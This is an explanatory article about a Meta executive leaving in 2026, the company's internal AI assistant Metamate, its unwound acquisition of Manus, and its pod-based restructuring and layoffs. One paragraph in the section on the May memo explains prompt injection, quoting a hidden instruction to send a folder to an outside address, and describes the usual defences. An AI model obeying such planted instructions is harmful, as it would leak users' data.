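# Emily Dalton Smith's departure from Meta and the company's internal AI overhaul in 2026

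## Who left Meta in June 2026, and what was announced?

Emily Dalton Smith, a technology executive who joined Meta in 2015, when it was called Facebook, told colleagues in an internal announcement on 17 June 2026 that she was leaving. She had spent about two months leading product work on the artificial intelligence (AI) tools that Meta's own employees use. Product work means deciding what software should do and which parts engineers should build first.

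The public knows of the announcement through Reuters, whose reporters saw it the same day. The first report, Paul's *Exclusive-Meta head of product for 'AI for work' transformation is leaving company*, was three sentences long. Most of the detail comes from a longer Reuters report, *Meta head of product for 'AI for work' transformation is leaving company*. Dalton Smith wrote that she would stay on to work with Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, on moving her team to "what's next", but did not explain the phrase. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on whether she was leaving and said only that the company was still building AI tools into Metamate, its main internal AI assistant.

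The news rested on a single memo, read by a single news agency, and Meta had not confirmed it. The memo was still good evidence because Dalton Smith wrote it about her own departure. Nobody had publicly set a date for her to leave, according to National Technology News' *Meta executive overseeing internal AI restructuring set to quit*. The Next Web's *Meta executive leading internal AI overhaul departs after two months* reported that Meta had not named a successor, given a reason for her departure, or said where she was going next.

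Her team's work was part of a plan to reorganise Meta around AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to carry out a task of several steps using tools, files and other programs. If an employee needs a sales presentation, a chatbot can suggest wording for the slides, while an agent can look up the sales figures in the company's files, draw the charts and assemble the slides for the employee to check. According to Reuters, Meta's restructuring aimed for agents that could do, on their own, tasks that its staff were doing.

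Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's co-founder and chief executive, was building a personal agent to help him do his job and eventually wanted every employee to have an AI helper, according to Semafor's *Meta ramps up AI adoption push* (2026), which drew on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. He relied on Andrew Bosworth, who had been at the company since 2006 and chief technology officer since 2022, to achieve this. In March 2026 Bosworth took over AI for Work, the company-wide programme to get Meta's employees working with AI, from another executive, Guy Rosen. Shopifreaks' *Meta puts CTO Andrew Bosworth in charge of “AI For Work”* (2026) noted that until then he had concentrated on the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality business. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quoted a memo in which he foresaw agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct them and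 review what they produce.

Dalton Smith worked on Meta's internal AI tools, which are separate from its AI products for the public. The public products include language models, such as the Muse Spark family released in 2026 for Meta's social media platforms, and an assistant called Meta AI. PYMNTS's *Meta Wants AI to Become Every Employee’s Coworker* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company connected this assistant to inboxes and calendars so that it could handle tasks by itself. Staff use Metamate, an internal tool, to analyse data, schedule meetings and summarise documents, according to National Technology News, which also reported that Meta said at a conference in January that half its workforce used it every day. Dalton Smith's departure therefore concerned how Meta's employees work, and had at most an indirect bearing on the models with which Meta competes against OpenAI and Google.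 The Next Web called the internal work less glamorous than the race to build models but arguably more consequential for how Meta runs from day to day.

### Her career before April 2026

Dalton Smith came to Meta from education and charity work. She began as a speechwriter and policy analyst at the State University of New York, according to a short biography, XPRIZE's *Emily Dalton Smith*, and then moved to Arizona State University, where she was special assistant to the provost and a director in its online teaching arm. While there, she helped start a conference on education technology, which drew 198 people in its first year. The conference led to her next job, according to an interview from late 2021, Loyd's *Emily Dalton Smith, Vice President of Product Management at Meta*. A woman from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation asked her after a panel whether she had ever thought of working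 there, and she answered, "Yeah, in my dreams." She became a senior program officer at the foundation and managed its investments in personalised learning software for schools.

Dalton Smith started at Facebook in 2015 as a strategic partnerships manager for Social Good, the group that worked with charities, and by February 2019 she had become its director of partnerships. She held that title when a journalist met her at a company event for community organisers, described in Cheney's *Social good organizations on Facebook seek improvements in tech and trust* (2019). She was there to discuss new features for charitable giving and blood donation, which she said the company built in response to feedback from users.

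By the late-2021 interview she was vice president of product management and head of social impact. Her product team built birthday fundraisers, voting reminders on Instagram, a tool for finding Covid-19 vaccines and an information centre for the 2020 American election. By her account, nearly 40 million people used the election tools and more than 4 million registered to vote with them. She also admitted to Loyd that the team's first fundraising product, which helped charities ask for money themselves, did badly because people used Facebook to connect with other people, not organisations. The team rebuilt it so that users asked their own friends, and donations passed $5 billion. A year later she put the total for Facebook and Instagram at over $7 billion.

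She then moved to Threads, Meta's short-text rival to Twitter. Threads launched in July 2023 and had 100 million users within five days, which Zuckerberg credited to a relatively small team, according to Robison's *Mark Zuckerberg says Threads launch proves the power of a lean team* (2023). Women in Product's *Emily Dalton Smith*, a biography for a 2025 conference, gives her title as head of product, which is one level below running the app. In July 2025 Meta named Connor Hayes as Threads' first dedicated leader and said that all Threads product managers would report through him, according to Axios' *Meta names Connor Hayes head of Threads* (2025). If Dalton Smith was still in the post when he started that September, she presumably reported to him too.

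Dalton Smith must have moved to Threads at some point between November 2022 and 2025, but the exact date is hard to establish. An online profile, The Org's *Emily Dalton Smith*, lists her as head of product at Threads from September 2021, nearly two years before the app launched. That cannot be right, because in November 2022 she signed a post on Meta's own site about matching donations to charities, *New Way to Support Nonprofits This Giving Season* (2022), as vice president of product management and social impact. The same profile lists her as a vice president from March 2015, her first month at the company, when she was a partnerships manager. Her role may well have changed in 2021, since National Technology News also dates her shift to product management to that year, but her work was still on charity and civic life. The simplest guess is that a later title has overwritten an earlier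 one in the profile.

In April 2026, Meta told employees that Emily Dalton Smith would lead product work on its internal AI tools as part of Bosworth's Agent Transformation Accelerator plan. She had been at the company for eleven years by then.

### How the coverage went wrong

Two days after the announcement, the French technology site Clubic misreported Emily Dalton Smith, a long-serving employee, as a new hire. According to the headline of Clubic's *Des nouvelles de chez Meta* (2026), she had arrived two months earlier to oversee the company's turn to AI and was already slamming the door on her way out. The first paragraph describes her as "recrutée en avril" (recruited in April), though it ends by correctly counting the two months from her appointment. A few lines later, the article gives 2015 as the year she joined and mentions her senior post at Threads. Readers who stopped at the headline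 would have come away thinking she was an outsider who saw Meta's AI plans and quickly left.

The mistake probably started with a Reuters sentence saying that her departure came about two months after Meta told employees she would be leading the work. It is accurate to paraphrase this as Meta having "put her in charge" two months earlier, but false to say that she "arrived" or was "hired" then. The Next Web made the same mistake in its opening paragraph, which said she had joined in 2015 and, one sentence later, referred to the work "she was hired to lead". Clubic added the idiom of slamming the door, which suggests an abrupt or angry exit. According to Reuters, the memo said she would stay to help with the transition.

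Some outlets also overstated her job. Reuters reported that she oversaw "a key piece" of the restructuring, but The Next Web wrote that she had been running the company's whole push to reorganise itself around AI agents. In Pakistan, The News International's *Meta's top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026) gave her a rank that Reuters had not, and reported that Meta had appointed her to lead the AI for Work initiative, which was Bosworth's job. A promotional line attached to Clubic's article called her the head of Meta's AI strategy. Reuters' headline may have contributed to the confusion. "Head of product for 'AI for work' transformation" is accurate, but a reader who is hurried or unfamiliar with technology companies could miss that a head of product answers to whoever leads the programme.

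Nothing in these outlets' reports suggests that they had seen the memo. The News International published its version at 2.59 p.m. New York time on the day of the announcement. Below the headline, it repeated the opening sentence of Reuters' first, three-sentence version almost word for word. It also added "Here's Why" to the headline, although Reuters had reported no reason for her departure. The other articles generally stay fairly close to Reuters in the body but exaggerate in the headline and opening lines, where writers with no new facts have to make their pieces look different. The Next Web is a partial exception because it attributed the news of her exit to "people familiar with the matter", which could mean that it had its own sources, though they would have added little new information.

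Several reports also implied that she had already left. The Next Web's headline says she is departing after two months, and People Matters' *Meta executive behind controversial AI overhaul and layoffs exits company* puts her exit in the present tense, though both articles say she was staying for a while. Both also filled in what she had left vague. The Next Web said she would remain until she had handed over to a replacement, and People Matters said Meta was searching for new leadership. Reuters reported neither a replacement nor a search. "What's next" could equally mean a new boss for the team, a merger with another team, or a different assignment.

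The most damaging error is also in the People Matters headline, which places her "behind" the layoffs. Meta had cut about a tenth of its workforce in May, and Reuters mentioned the cuts because they were part of the same restructuring and had angered the same employees. Reuters used "restructuring" for the tool-building, the job cuts and the transfers of staff to new units, which made it easy for a headline writer to link her to all three. The article itself lists the layoffs as part of the programme but describes her task as improving the company's AI infrastructure and speeding up its use.

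Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* for the American broadcaster NPR, reported that Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, announced the cuts in an internal memo in April. Gale presented them as part of an effort to run the company more efficiently. That same month, Bosworth wrote to employees that Dalton Smith was responsible for software: interfaces, memory systems, automations and the "shared product experiences" that would make AI useful to everyone at Meta.

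## What had she been put in charge of?

Dalton Smith's team belonged to Bosworth's Agent Transformation Accelerator (ATA), part of AI for Work. According to Shopifreaks, AI for Work was meant to help Meta compete with start-ups built around AI that had far fewer people. Semafor noted that Meta also wanted to remove layers of management and speed up work. When Bosworth took over from Guy Rosen, he pointed employees to the early pilots and to how quickly teams were adopting the tools.

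He added the programme to a job he already had. Meta's page about him lists him as head of Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses, and as leader of the "newly formed" ATA. According to the page, the ATA is meant to change how Meta works with agents and to speed up improvements to the company's core models. The first purpose can help the second, because when thousands of people use an assistant for real work, they leave a record of what they asked for and which answers they corrected, and a company can train models on such records. Whether Meta used conversations with its internal assistant in this way is not public.

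In his April memo Bosworth called Dalton Smith's team a "pod", Meta's word for a small team that takes the place of a larger group of specialists. Most of the items on his list of its duties, which Reuters quoted, have an ordinary meaning in software:

- An interface is the part that an employee sees, such as a chat window.
- Platform components are pieces that other teams can reuse, for instance a connection to the company calendar, so that ten teams do not write ten versions of it.
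- A memory system keeps information about someone's work from one session to the next.
- An automation runs without a fresh request, such as a summary of customer complaints every Monday morning.

"Shared product experiences" is vaguer. It probably meant that salespeople and engineers would use the same features, whereas previously each department had its own tool.

All of this is software that surrounds a language model. Meta Superintelligence Labs, a separate part of the company under chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, developed Meta's own models. Wang also took on some of the work on agents. Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reports that the founders and team of Dreamer, a start-up that helped people create their own agents, joined him in March 2026. Maher Saba, not Dalton Smith, ran Applied AI Engineering, a much larger unit that was also part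 of AI for Work.

She had no reported part in the staff transfers either. Gale, who had announced the layoffs, also announced the move of about 7,000 employees to AI teams, according to HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*. One of the receiving groups was "ATA XFN" (XFN is company shorthand for cross-functional, meaning staff from several professions). The shared name helps explain why some readers connected Dalton Smith with the transfers, but her product team was separate from the decision to move people into the ATA.

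She therefore had limited control over the result. A product team can connect an assistant to more files, make it easier to use and decide which tasks it should handle. If the model behind it keeps misreading spreadsheets, the team can work around the fault, wait for a better model or switch to another company's.

### Metamate and the tools around it

The main product she took over was Metamate, which was then almost three years old. Meta began giving it to a small group of employees in June 2023, according to The Verge Today's *Meta is giving its employees access to an AI chatbot*. At that time, it was a chatbot that could use company data, summarise meetings, write code and help find faults in new features. Employees could also write their own prompts (instructions for the model) and share them with colleagues. Meta had talked to Microsoft and OpenAI about supplying the model.

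By August 2024, according to Analytics India Magazine, Metamate could also recap a person's recent work, search the company's internal wikis and draw charts from data. Teams could build their own agents with it in a scripting language similar to Python. The idea of agents inside Metamate therefore predates the ATA by well over a year. The 2026 plan was more ambitious because it was meant for everyone, not just engineers comfortable writing scripts.

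In December 2024, Metamate still needed OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside Meta's own Llama models to answer every kind of question well, according to Fortune (2024). One of the magazine's sources called Metamate "at least as good as an intern", which Fortune took to mean good at basic coding and weak at complex engineering. Fortune also said Metamate was originally named Code Compose. This seems inconsistent with the 2023 report, which already called the chatbot Metamate. Two tools may have merged, or people inside Meta may have stopped distinguishing them.

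Meta said in January 2026 that half its workforce used Metamate every day. That is about 39,000 people, based on the headcount of 77,986 that HR Reporter gave for the end of March. The figure doesn't measure how much each person used the assistant, so someone who asks for one meeting summary counts the same as someone who works with it all afternoon. Semafor also reported that AI use was a factor in performance reviews, which gave staff a reason to open it.

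Those employees had plenty of other AI tools. Engineers had Devmate, a coding assistant that ran partly on Claude, a model from Meta's rival Anthropic. They reported that it outperformed Meta's homegrown tools on complex tasks, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta adopts rival AI models to boost internal coding tools* (2025). LeadDev's *Meta lifts the lid on its WhatsCode AI agent* (2025) covered another coding assistant, WhatsCode, which eight Meta engineers had described in a paper. Mann reported in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Saba's unit wanted thousands of engineers to use a third, the in-house coding agent MetaCode. It may have come into wide use only after Dalton Smith's memo. Particle News, an aggregator and so a weaker source, also lists Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Code. Some staff also used Manus, an agent from a start-up Meta had bought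 in December.

A collection like this creates problems that aren't apparent from any single tool. An employee who finds a document with one assistant has to copy it into another to make a chart. Each tool needs its own connection to company files, and security staff have to check every connection. Information that one assistant has stored about a project isn't available in the others.

There is also a case for keeping the tools separate. WhatsCode had a narrow job and apparently did it well, increasing what LeadDev called "privacy coverage" 3.5-fold over 25 months. Engineers liked Devmate because it handled hard coding problems, and they would have had little reason to give it up for a general assistant that handled them worse. Consolidation helps if the shared tool can use the specialised ones, but if it replaces them, their best users lose the most.

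### What the May memo promised

In a May 2026 memo about the ATA, Dalton Smith told employees that Meta's internal tools were fragmented and that executives wanted to bring them together in Metamate. Metamate was to become "the starting point for all kinds of work", such as deep research, prototyping a new feature or making a sales presentation. She promised search across work files, a way to coordinate coding from a chat, "persistent memory" of people's work, and polished dashboards and small websites. She expected the new features by 1 June.

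That left a few weeks at most. Reuters wrote that the team planned to "pull in functionality" from other AI systems, so much of the software probably existed already and the team had to connect it. Meta has not published a design for any of these features, so the explanations below describe how companies generally build them. Meta's versions may differ.

Searching work files usually relies on a technique known as retrieval. A language model can use a company's documents only if other software places them in its prompt, and a prompt has room for a tiny share of what Meta's employees have written. The software therefore prepares an index in advance. It cuts each document into passages and converts every passage into a long list of numbers, an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an employee asks a question, the software converts the question too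 and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question, p is the passage, and a value near 1 means a close match. The software puts the best passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. An agent can also search again with different words, open a whole file or follow a link to another file.

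A close match can still be the wrong document. Last year's travel policy uses nearly the same words as this year's, so a search may return the old one, and the model will write a fluent answer from it. The search should also cover only files that the person asking may open, but an index often keeps its own copy of the permissions and can expose a newly locked file until that copy updates. Better search also brings up files that were mistakenly open to the whole company but that nobody had found before.

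The coding feature is less clear. Reuters described it as coordinating coding from chats, while National Technology News paraphrased it as generating code based on conversations, which chatbots had done for years. Reuters's wording suggests that an employee could assign jobs to one or more coding agents from within Metamate and follow their progress there.

Either version depends on tool calls. A language model produces only text, so engineers give it a list of described tools, and it can request one in a fixed format, such as by giving the name of a test program and the file to run it on. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the program and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then produces the next request. A coding agent may repeat this loop dozens of times as it opens files, edits them, runs tests and submits the change for a person to review.

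Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, a 20-step task comes out right about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Tests improve the odds, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody wrote a test for. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Instructions and documents reach the model in the same prompt, so a sentence hidden in a file ("send this folder to the following address") can lead the model to output the matching tool call. The usual defence is to limit what the agent may do with the employee's account and to ask for approval before it sends or deletes anything.

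"Persistent memory" is needed because a model does not change when people use it, so each conversation starts with nothing left over from the last. The surrounding software creates the effect of memory by saving notes, for instance that an employee works on advertising for small shops and wants short summaries, and adding the relevant ones to later prompts. This saves people from explaining their project every morning, but it also preserves errors. A note that was wrong when saved, or that became wrong when the employee changed teams, will keep affecting answers until someone deletes it. A running record of a person's work is also sensitive in any company, so the designers have to decide who else can read it and how long to keep it. Reuters gave no details of Meta's rules on this.

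To make a dashboard or small website, the model writes the code for the page and the database queries that supply its figures. Anyone can then get a chart by describing it, without waiting for an analyst. But the page can look finished even when a query is wrong, for example because it counts accounts when the reader expects people. Sharing the page creates another problem. If it fetches data with its creator's permissions, some viewers will see figures they couldn't have looked up themselves. If it uses each viewer's permissions, colleagues may see different figures on the same page.

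### A sales presentation, from request to slides

The sales presentation, one of Dalton Smith's examples, would use most of these features. Suppose a saleswoman at Meta is about to meet a shoe retailer that advertises on Instagram. She asks the assistant for six slides on how the retailer's spending changed between the first and second quarters, with a proposal for the autumn.

The software adds two stored notes to her request: she uses the company's plain template, and this client wants figures in euros. It sends everything to the model with the list of tools. The model's first output is a search of her files, which returns last quarter's presentation and the minutes of a meeting where the retailer complained about too many similar adverts. Its next output is a query to the advertising database. The query runs with the saleswoman's permissions, so it can access only her clients' data. It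 returns €2.0 million for the first quarter and €2.3 million for the second.

The model then writes a few lines of code that calculate the increase, 15%, and draw a chart. Calculating the figure in code is safer than having the model write it directly, because language models sometimes produce wrong figures in fluent prose. Another tool places the chart and the text in the template. The saleswoman receives a draft with links to the sources, corrects the proposal for the autumn, and sends it.

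Suppose the agent's file search had turned up a spreadsheet of forecasts, with €2.6 million for the second quarter, and the agent had so skipped the database. The slides would show an increase of 30%. Every later step would still run properly and the chart would look just as neat, so only someone who opened the source or knew the account, perhaps the client, would notice the mistake. The employee's role in Bosworth's scheme, to direct agents and review their work, therefore takes real effort. If checking every figure takes as long as looking it up, the tool saves her little more than the layout work.

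She might prefer to send her colleagues a small interactive page for comparing this client with others. Dalton Smith's memo named an outside source, Manus, for that feature.

### Manus and the Chinese order

Manus is a general-purpose AI agent from Butterfly Effect, a company that began in China. It reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue (what its subscriptions would bring in over a year at the current rate) eight months after launch, according to Fortune (2025). The company's early backers included the Chinese technology company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG. In 2025 the American firm Benchmark joined a $75 million funding round, and the company moved to Singapore that July.

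Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for around $2 billion. The purchase was its third-largest, according to Yicai Global's *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus*. Meta planned to keep selling Manus as a separate service while building its technology into products such as the Meta AI assistant.

The political trouble came from Beijing, although the risk had at first seemed to lie in Washington. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, had attacked Benchmark for putting American money into what he saw as a Chinese rival. Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. According to a second article in Fortune (2025), this should help avoid trouble with American politicians and regulators.

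In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said that the government would examine whether the sale followed its rules on export controls, technology trade and foreign investment. A specialist told Yicai Global that a central question was whether Manus's core technology was on China's list of technologies that companies may not export freely. If it was, moving the head office to Singapore would not have settled the question. Meta replied in March that the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected a good outcome, according to Quartz (2026). That month the authorities called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country.

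On 27 April, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued a one-line statement prohibiting the foreign investment in Manus and telling the parties to withdraw from the deal. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the move unexpected. The order came from the commission's office for security reviews of foreign investment, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

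Undoing the purchase was harder than blocking it would have been. The sale had closed four months earlier and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, so the parties had to "unscramble the eggs", as the law firm O'Melveny put it in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). They could return shares and money, but it is much less clear how a company returns what its engineers have learned, and former Manus employees were working at Meta's Singapore site.

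Dalton Smith wrote her memo in May, after the order, and still listed dashboards and small websites from Manus among the features due on 1 June. Meta then barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). This cut off the company data that the dashboard feature depended on. Meta also told its own staff to phase out Manus, Stan reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026).

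Her team could in principle have built similar features from scratch. Reuters called the inclusion of "Manus-like features" especially sensitive. If the Chinese authorities objected to the transfer of technology, they might regard a copy made by people who had seen the original as the same transfer. It is not public how Meta resolved this or whether the dashboards reached Metamate on time. No outlet reported that the dispute had anything to do with her decision to leave, but a foreign government's decision, which a head of product could not influence, had disrupted one of the features she had promised.

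Manus's separation from Meta took the rest of the summer. In June the founders were trying to raise about $1 billion to buy the company back, but two days after Dalton Smith's announcement, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) put the price at $2 billion, with HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent taking part. The investors had completed the purchase by 12 August, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark stayed out, and Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. Meta seems to have recovered roughly what it paid for Manus.

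The separation also affected customers. Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete the data some of them had generated since the day Meta bought the company, to comply with regulators in certain countries. Those affected had until 23 August to back up their data, which they could restore two days later.

Manus was operating independently under its founders again by the beginning of September, according to *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (Caixin, 2026). On 8 October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (AsiaOne, 2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. A week later, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) described the company as back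 in the Chinese market, which Meta had promised Manus would leave.

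## How did Meta plan to reorganise its workforce around AI?

While Dalton Smith's team worked on software for every employee, Meta's leaders were planning for a company in which AI agents did much of the work and many teams needed far fewer people. They called the plan Project OT, short for "Organization Transformation". The Reuters reporter Katie Paul made it public on 26 August 2026, ten weeks after Dalton Smith announced her departure, in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Paul drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on conversations with more than 20 people who knew the company's inner workings, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026).

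Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised the plan in January 2026 at his compound in Hawaii, where they hold an annual retreat. They wanted Meta to become "AI native", a business term for a company that designs its jobs around AI rather than adding AI to existing jobs. AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people would oversee them. Reuters based this description on one planning document and three people familiar with the project.

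Two of those three people said that executives had explored shrinking many teams by up to 60%. In another internal document, a human-resources executive projected that the layoffs would be at least as big as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about a quarter of its staff. In the planning documents, the restructuring was scheduled in two waves, in May and November. Meta would also close open positions and push out people it considered poor performers.

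A 60% cut to some teams is compatible with a 25% cut to the company. If those teams held 40% of the staff and nobody cut from them moved elsewhere in Meta, the company would shrink by 24%. Transfers to other teams would reduce the number of layoffs, and cuts elsewhere would increase it. Meta employed 77,986 people at the end of March, so a 25% cut would be about 19,500 people.

Dalton Smith took up her post between the retreat and the first wave. The published accounts do not name her among the planners, but the plan needed tools like hers, because a team that gives up half its members can keep its workload only if something else does those members' work.

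### Where the idea came from

Meta executives had been interested in small teams since at least 2025. That year the chief data officer, Alex Schultz, and the head of product, Naomi Gleit, visited Asia and admired how start-ups there had organised their staff around AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. In June 2026 Gleit told Reuters that she had spent long periods at Meta's Singapore office and that its working methods had inspired some teams in California and New York. She also said that many of the ideas came from the bottom up, which is plausible for the working methods but unlikely for the layoffs.

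In one experiment, product executive Ime Archibong set up five pods in 2025, each with two or three engineers and a designer who worked with AI tools, according to TechSpot. The pods had to build prototypes in four-week sprints, whereas Meta's teams had been planning in six-month cycles. Archibong compared the method to a fast break in basketball, in which a team gets more and better shots by attacking before the defence is ready. He expected AI to let the pods explore more ideas at less cost. A pilot like this can show whether a small group builds prototypes quickly, but it provides little evidence that the same group could keep an old and heavily used product running.

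In October 2025 Alexandr Wang justified cutting about 600 jobs in Meta's AI division with a similar argument. With a smaller team, he wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025), "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have more scope and impact. Early in 2026 Meta tried pods on a larger scale, with about 1,000 people who made developer tools in Reality Labs. Their new titles included "AI Builder" and "AI Pod Lead", and engineers might take on design work, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*. The pilot aimed for a major jump in both productivity and quality, according to the memo about it.

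Zuckerberg explained the hurry at a company meeting in July 2026. When planning started in January and February, he said, "our top people" were worried that Meta would not adapt fast enough. Executives were also "super optimistic" about coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026). He said this after the plan had gone wrong, so he had some reason to stress how widely his executives had shared the optimism.

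In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely offers a hunch that Zuckerberg may fear a start-up will do to Meta what Facebook did to Myspace. Facebook overtook Myspace from 2008 with about half as many employees, because it improved its product faster. The hunch fits what Zuckerberg said in July and helps explain why Meta would take such a risk despite record revenue and profits.

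Cost was also a factor in the layoffs. Reuters first reported them in March and linked them to the cost of AI infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026). TechSpot adds that Meta meant to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers. "Talent-dense" therefore meant fewer people, some of them on much higher pay. Meta built a human-resources tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including hypothetical employees called "10X Performers", a software industry term for people who achieve ten times as much as a typical colleague.

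### How a pod was supposed to work

An internal post called the AI-Native Playbook described the new structure. A pod of three to five people would replace a product team of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and "agent-assisted analysis" would help set their daily priorities. Meta would remove layers of middle management, and each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people.

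Suppose twelve people look after the birthday fundraisers that Dalton Smith's old team built: seven engineers, two designers, an analyst, a product manager and a team manager. Under the playbook, four builders might take over. Agents sort through users' complaints overnight and find that many people abandon a donation at the payment page. One builder, who trained as a designer, sketches a simpler page and has a coding agent write it. Another, a former engineer, reviews the code and releases the page to a small share of users as a test. The change passes through two people instead of the five it might have passed through in the old team, but both have to judge work outside their training.

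Going from twelve people to four is a cut of two-thirds. The playbook's full range runs from a 50% cut (10 people to 5) to an 85% cut (20 to 3). If one pod took over all the work of one team, the scenarios of up to 60% were therefore towards the low end of that range.

By June at least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted pods, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. That count doesn't measure how many jobs the pods replaced, because a company can create pods without cutting anyone. It can divide a team of 20 into five pods of four and give each pod part of the old team's work or a new project.

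The unit head's job changed at least as much. Someone with 30 people in pods of five would oversee 6 pods, and someone with 50 people in pods of three would oversee about 16. Meeting each person alone for half an hour a week would take between 15 and 25 hours. Under the playbook, unit heads would get support from human-resources staff and unspecified "AI systems". Meta declined to explain that phrase to Reuters, but said that people, not AI, decided performance ratings and promotions.

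Under what Meta called the "village approach", pod leads ran the daily work but had no formal managerial authority. One complained in an internal post that they had no manager training or access to "ratings & manager tools". Pod leads knew who did good work but could not rate it, so the unit head rated dozens of people while seeing little of what most of them did.

Such wide spans can work under certain conditions. Stanier, quoted by LeadDev, said that managers responsible for dozens of people have to let others make most decisions. Every project needs a named person accountable for it, and staff have to write things down so that information does not get stuck with a few people. The manager should go deep on the two or three most critical matters rather than follow fifty superficially. A company probably needs more than the few weeks between a reorganisation and a round of layoffs to build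 these habits.

### Can three to five people do the work?

The argument for small teams is partly arithmetic. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so three people form 3 pairs, five form 10, ten form 45 and 20 form 190. This is Wang's point about conversations, and it explains why adding people to a late project can make it later.

Splitting a team into pods reduces coordination less when the pods' work overlaps. If a team of 15 splits into three pods of five, the number of pairs of people who share a team falls from 105 to 30. But when two pods change the same payment system, someone from each still has to talk to the other. Small teams are therefore fastest when each can own something largely self-contained, such as a new app. Zuckerberg had credited a small team with the launch of Threads, which had little existing software of its own to maintain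 and no existing users to disrupt.

Gergely accepts that a small team can do better than a large one, for example if its members are very senior, know their field and no longer care much about professional growth. He also agrees that teams at start-ups are getting smaller. But start-ups mostly stay small by hiring slowly, whereas Meta wanted to become small within a year, through layoffs and sudden transfers. The companies that executives visited on their tour of Asia had never been large, so the executives could not have seen there how shrinking this way affects a company.

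One practical difficulty is on-call duty, in which engineers take turns responding when software breaks at night or at the weekend. Gergely puts the minimum for a healthy rota at six engineers. If turns last a week, each engineer is then on call for about nine weeks a year. In a pod with three engineers, each is on call for about 17 weeks, and when one goes on holiday the other two alternate. A designer who now has the title of builder probably can't take a turn, since the work can include repairing a database. Two pods can share a rota, but then about half the alarms will concern software that the engineer on duty didn't help build.

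Absences also cause trouble during the day. If three people are away at once because of holiday, illness or appointments, a team of 15 still has twelve at work, but a pod of five has only two. Agents can fill part of the gap by writing code or answering routine questions, but someone still has to approve what they do.

Large teams also hold knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why a strange-looking line of code must stay or which advertiser will object to a change. Gergely talked to teams that lost this knowledge when Meta moved key engineers to work on training data. Dalton Smith's planned search across work files could have recovered only what people had recorded. Gergely also says that engineers learn judgment from colleagues who criticise their work, and a junior in a pod of three has at most two such colleagues. The design relies on people who can tell good output from bad,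 so a company that stops training them will run short in a few years.

These objections are stronger for some of Meta's teams than for others. A pod could reasonably build an experimental feature that the company can drop if it fails. Leaving the same number of people in charge of the systems that log users in or charge advertisers is much riskier. Meta said major units were outside the exercise, which suggests its planners saw some such difference, but it did not name them.

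### What Meta carried out in May

Most employees knew nothing about Project OT when Reuters reported in March that Meta might lay off 20% or more of its workforce. The company called the report "speculative". Its leaders mostly avoided the subject with ordinary staff and told senior managers to say that jobs would "evolve" because of AI. In April Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 10% of its workforce.

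The reorganisation began on Monday 18 May with a memo from Janelle Gale. Employees moved to new groups that worked on AI products, including agents and apps. Gale wrote that the new structure would be "flatter", with "smaller teams", and that she believed it would make people more productive and their work more rewarding, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts*. The layoffs followed on Wednesday 20 May. Meta spokesperson Erica Sackin confirmed that day that the company had notified the people affected, but she would not say which teams were growing or shrinking, according to Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026).

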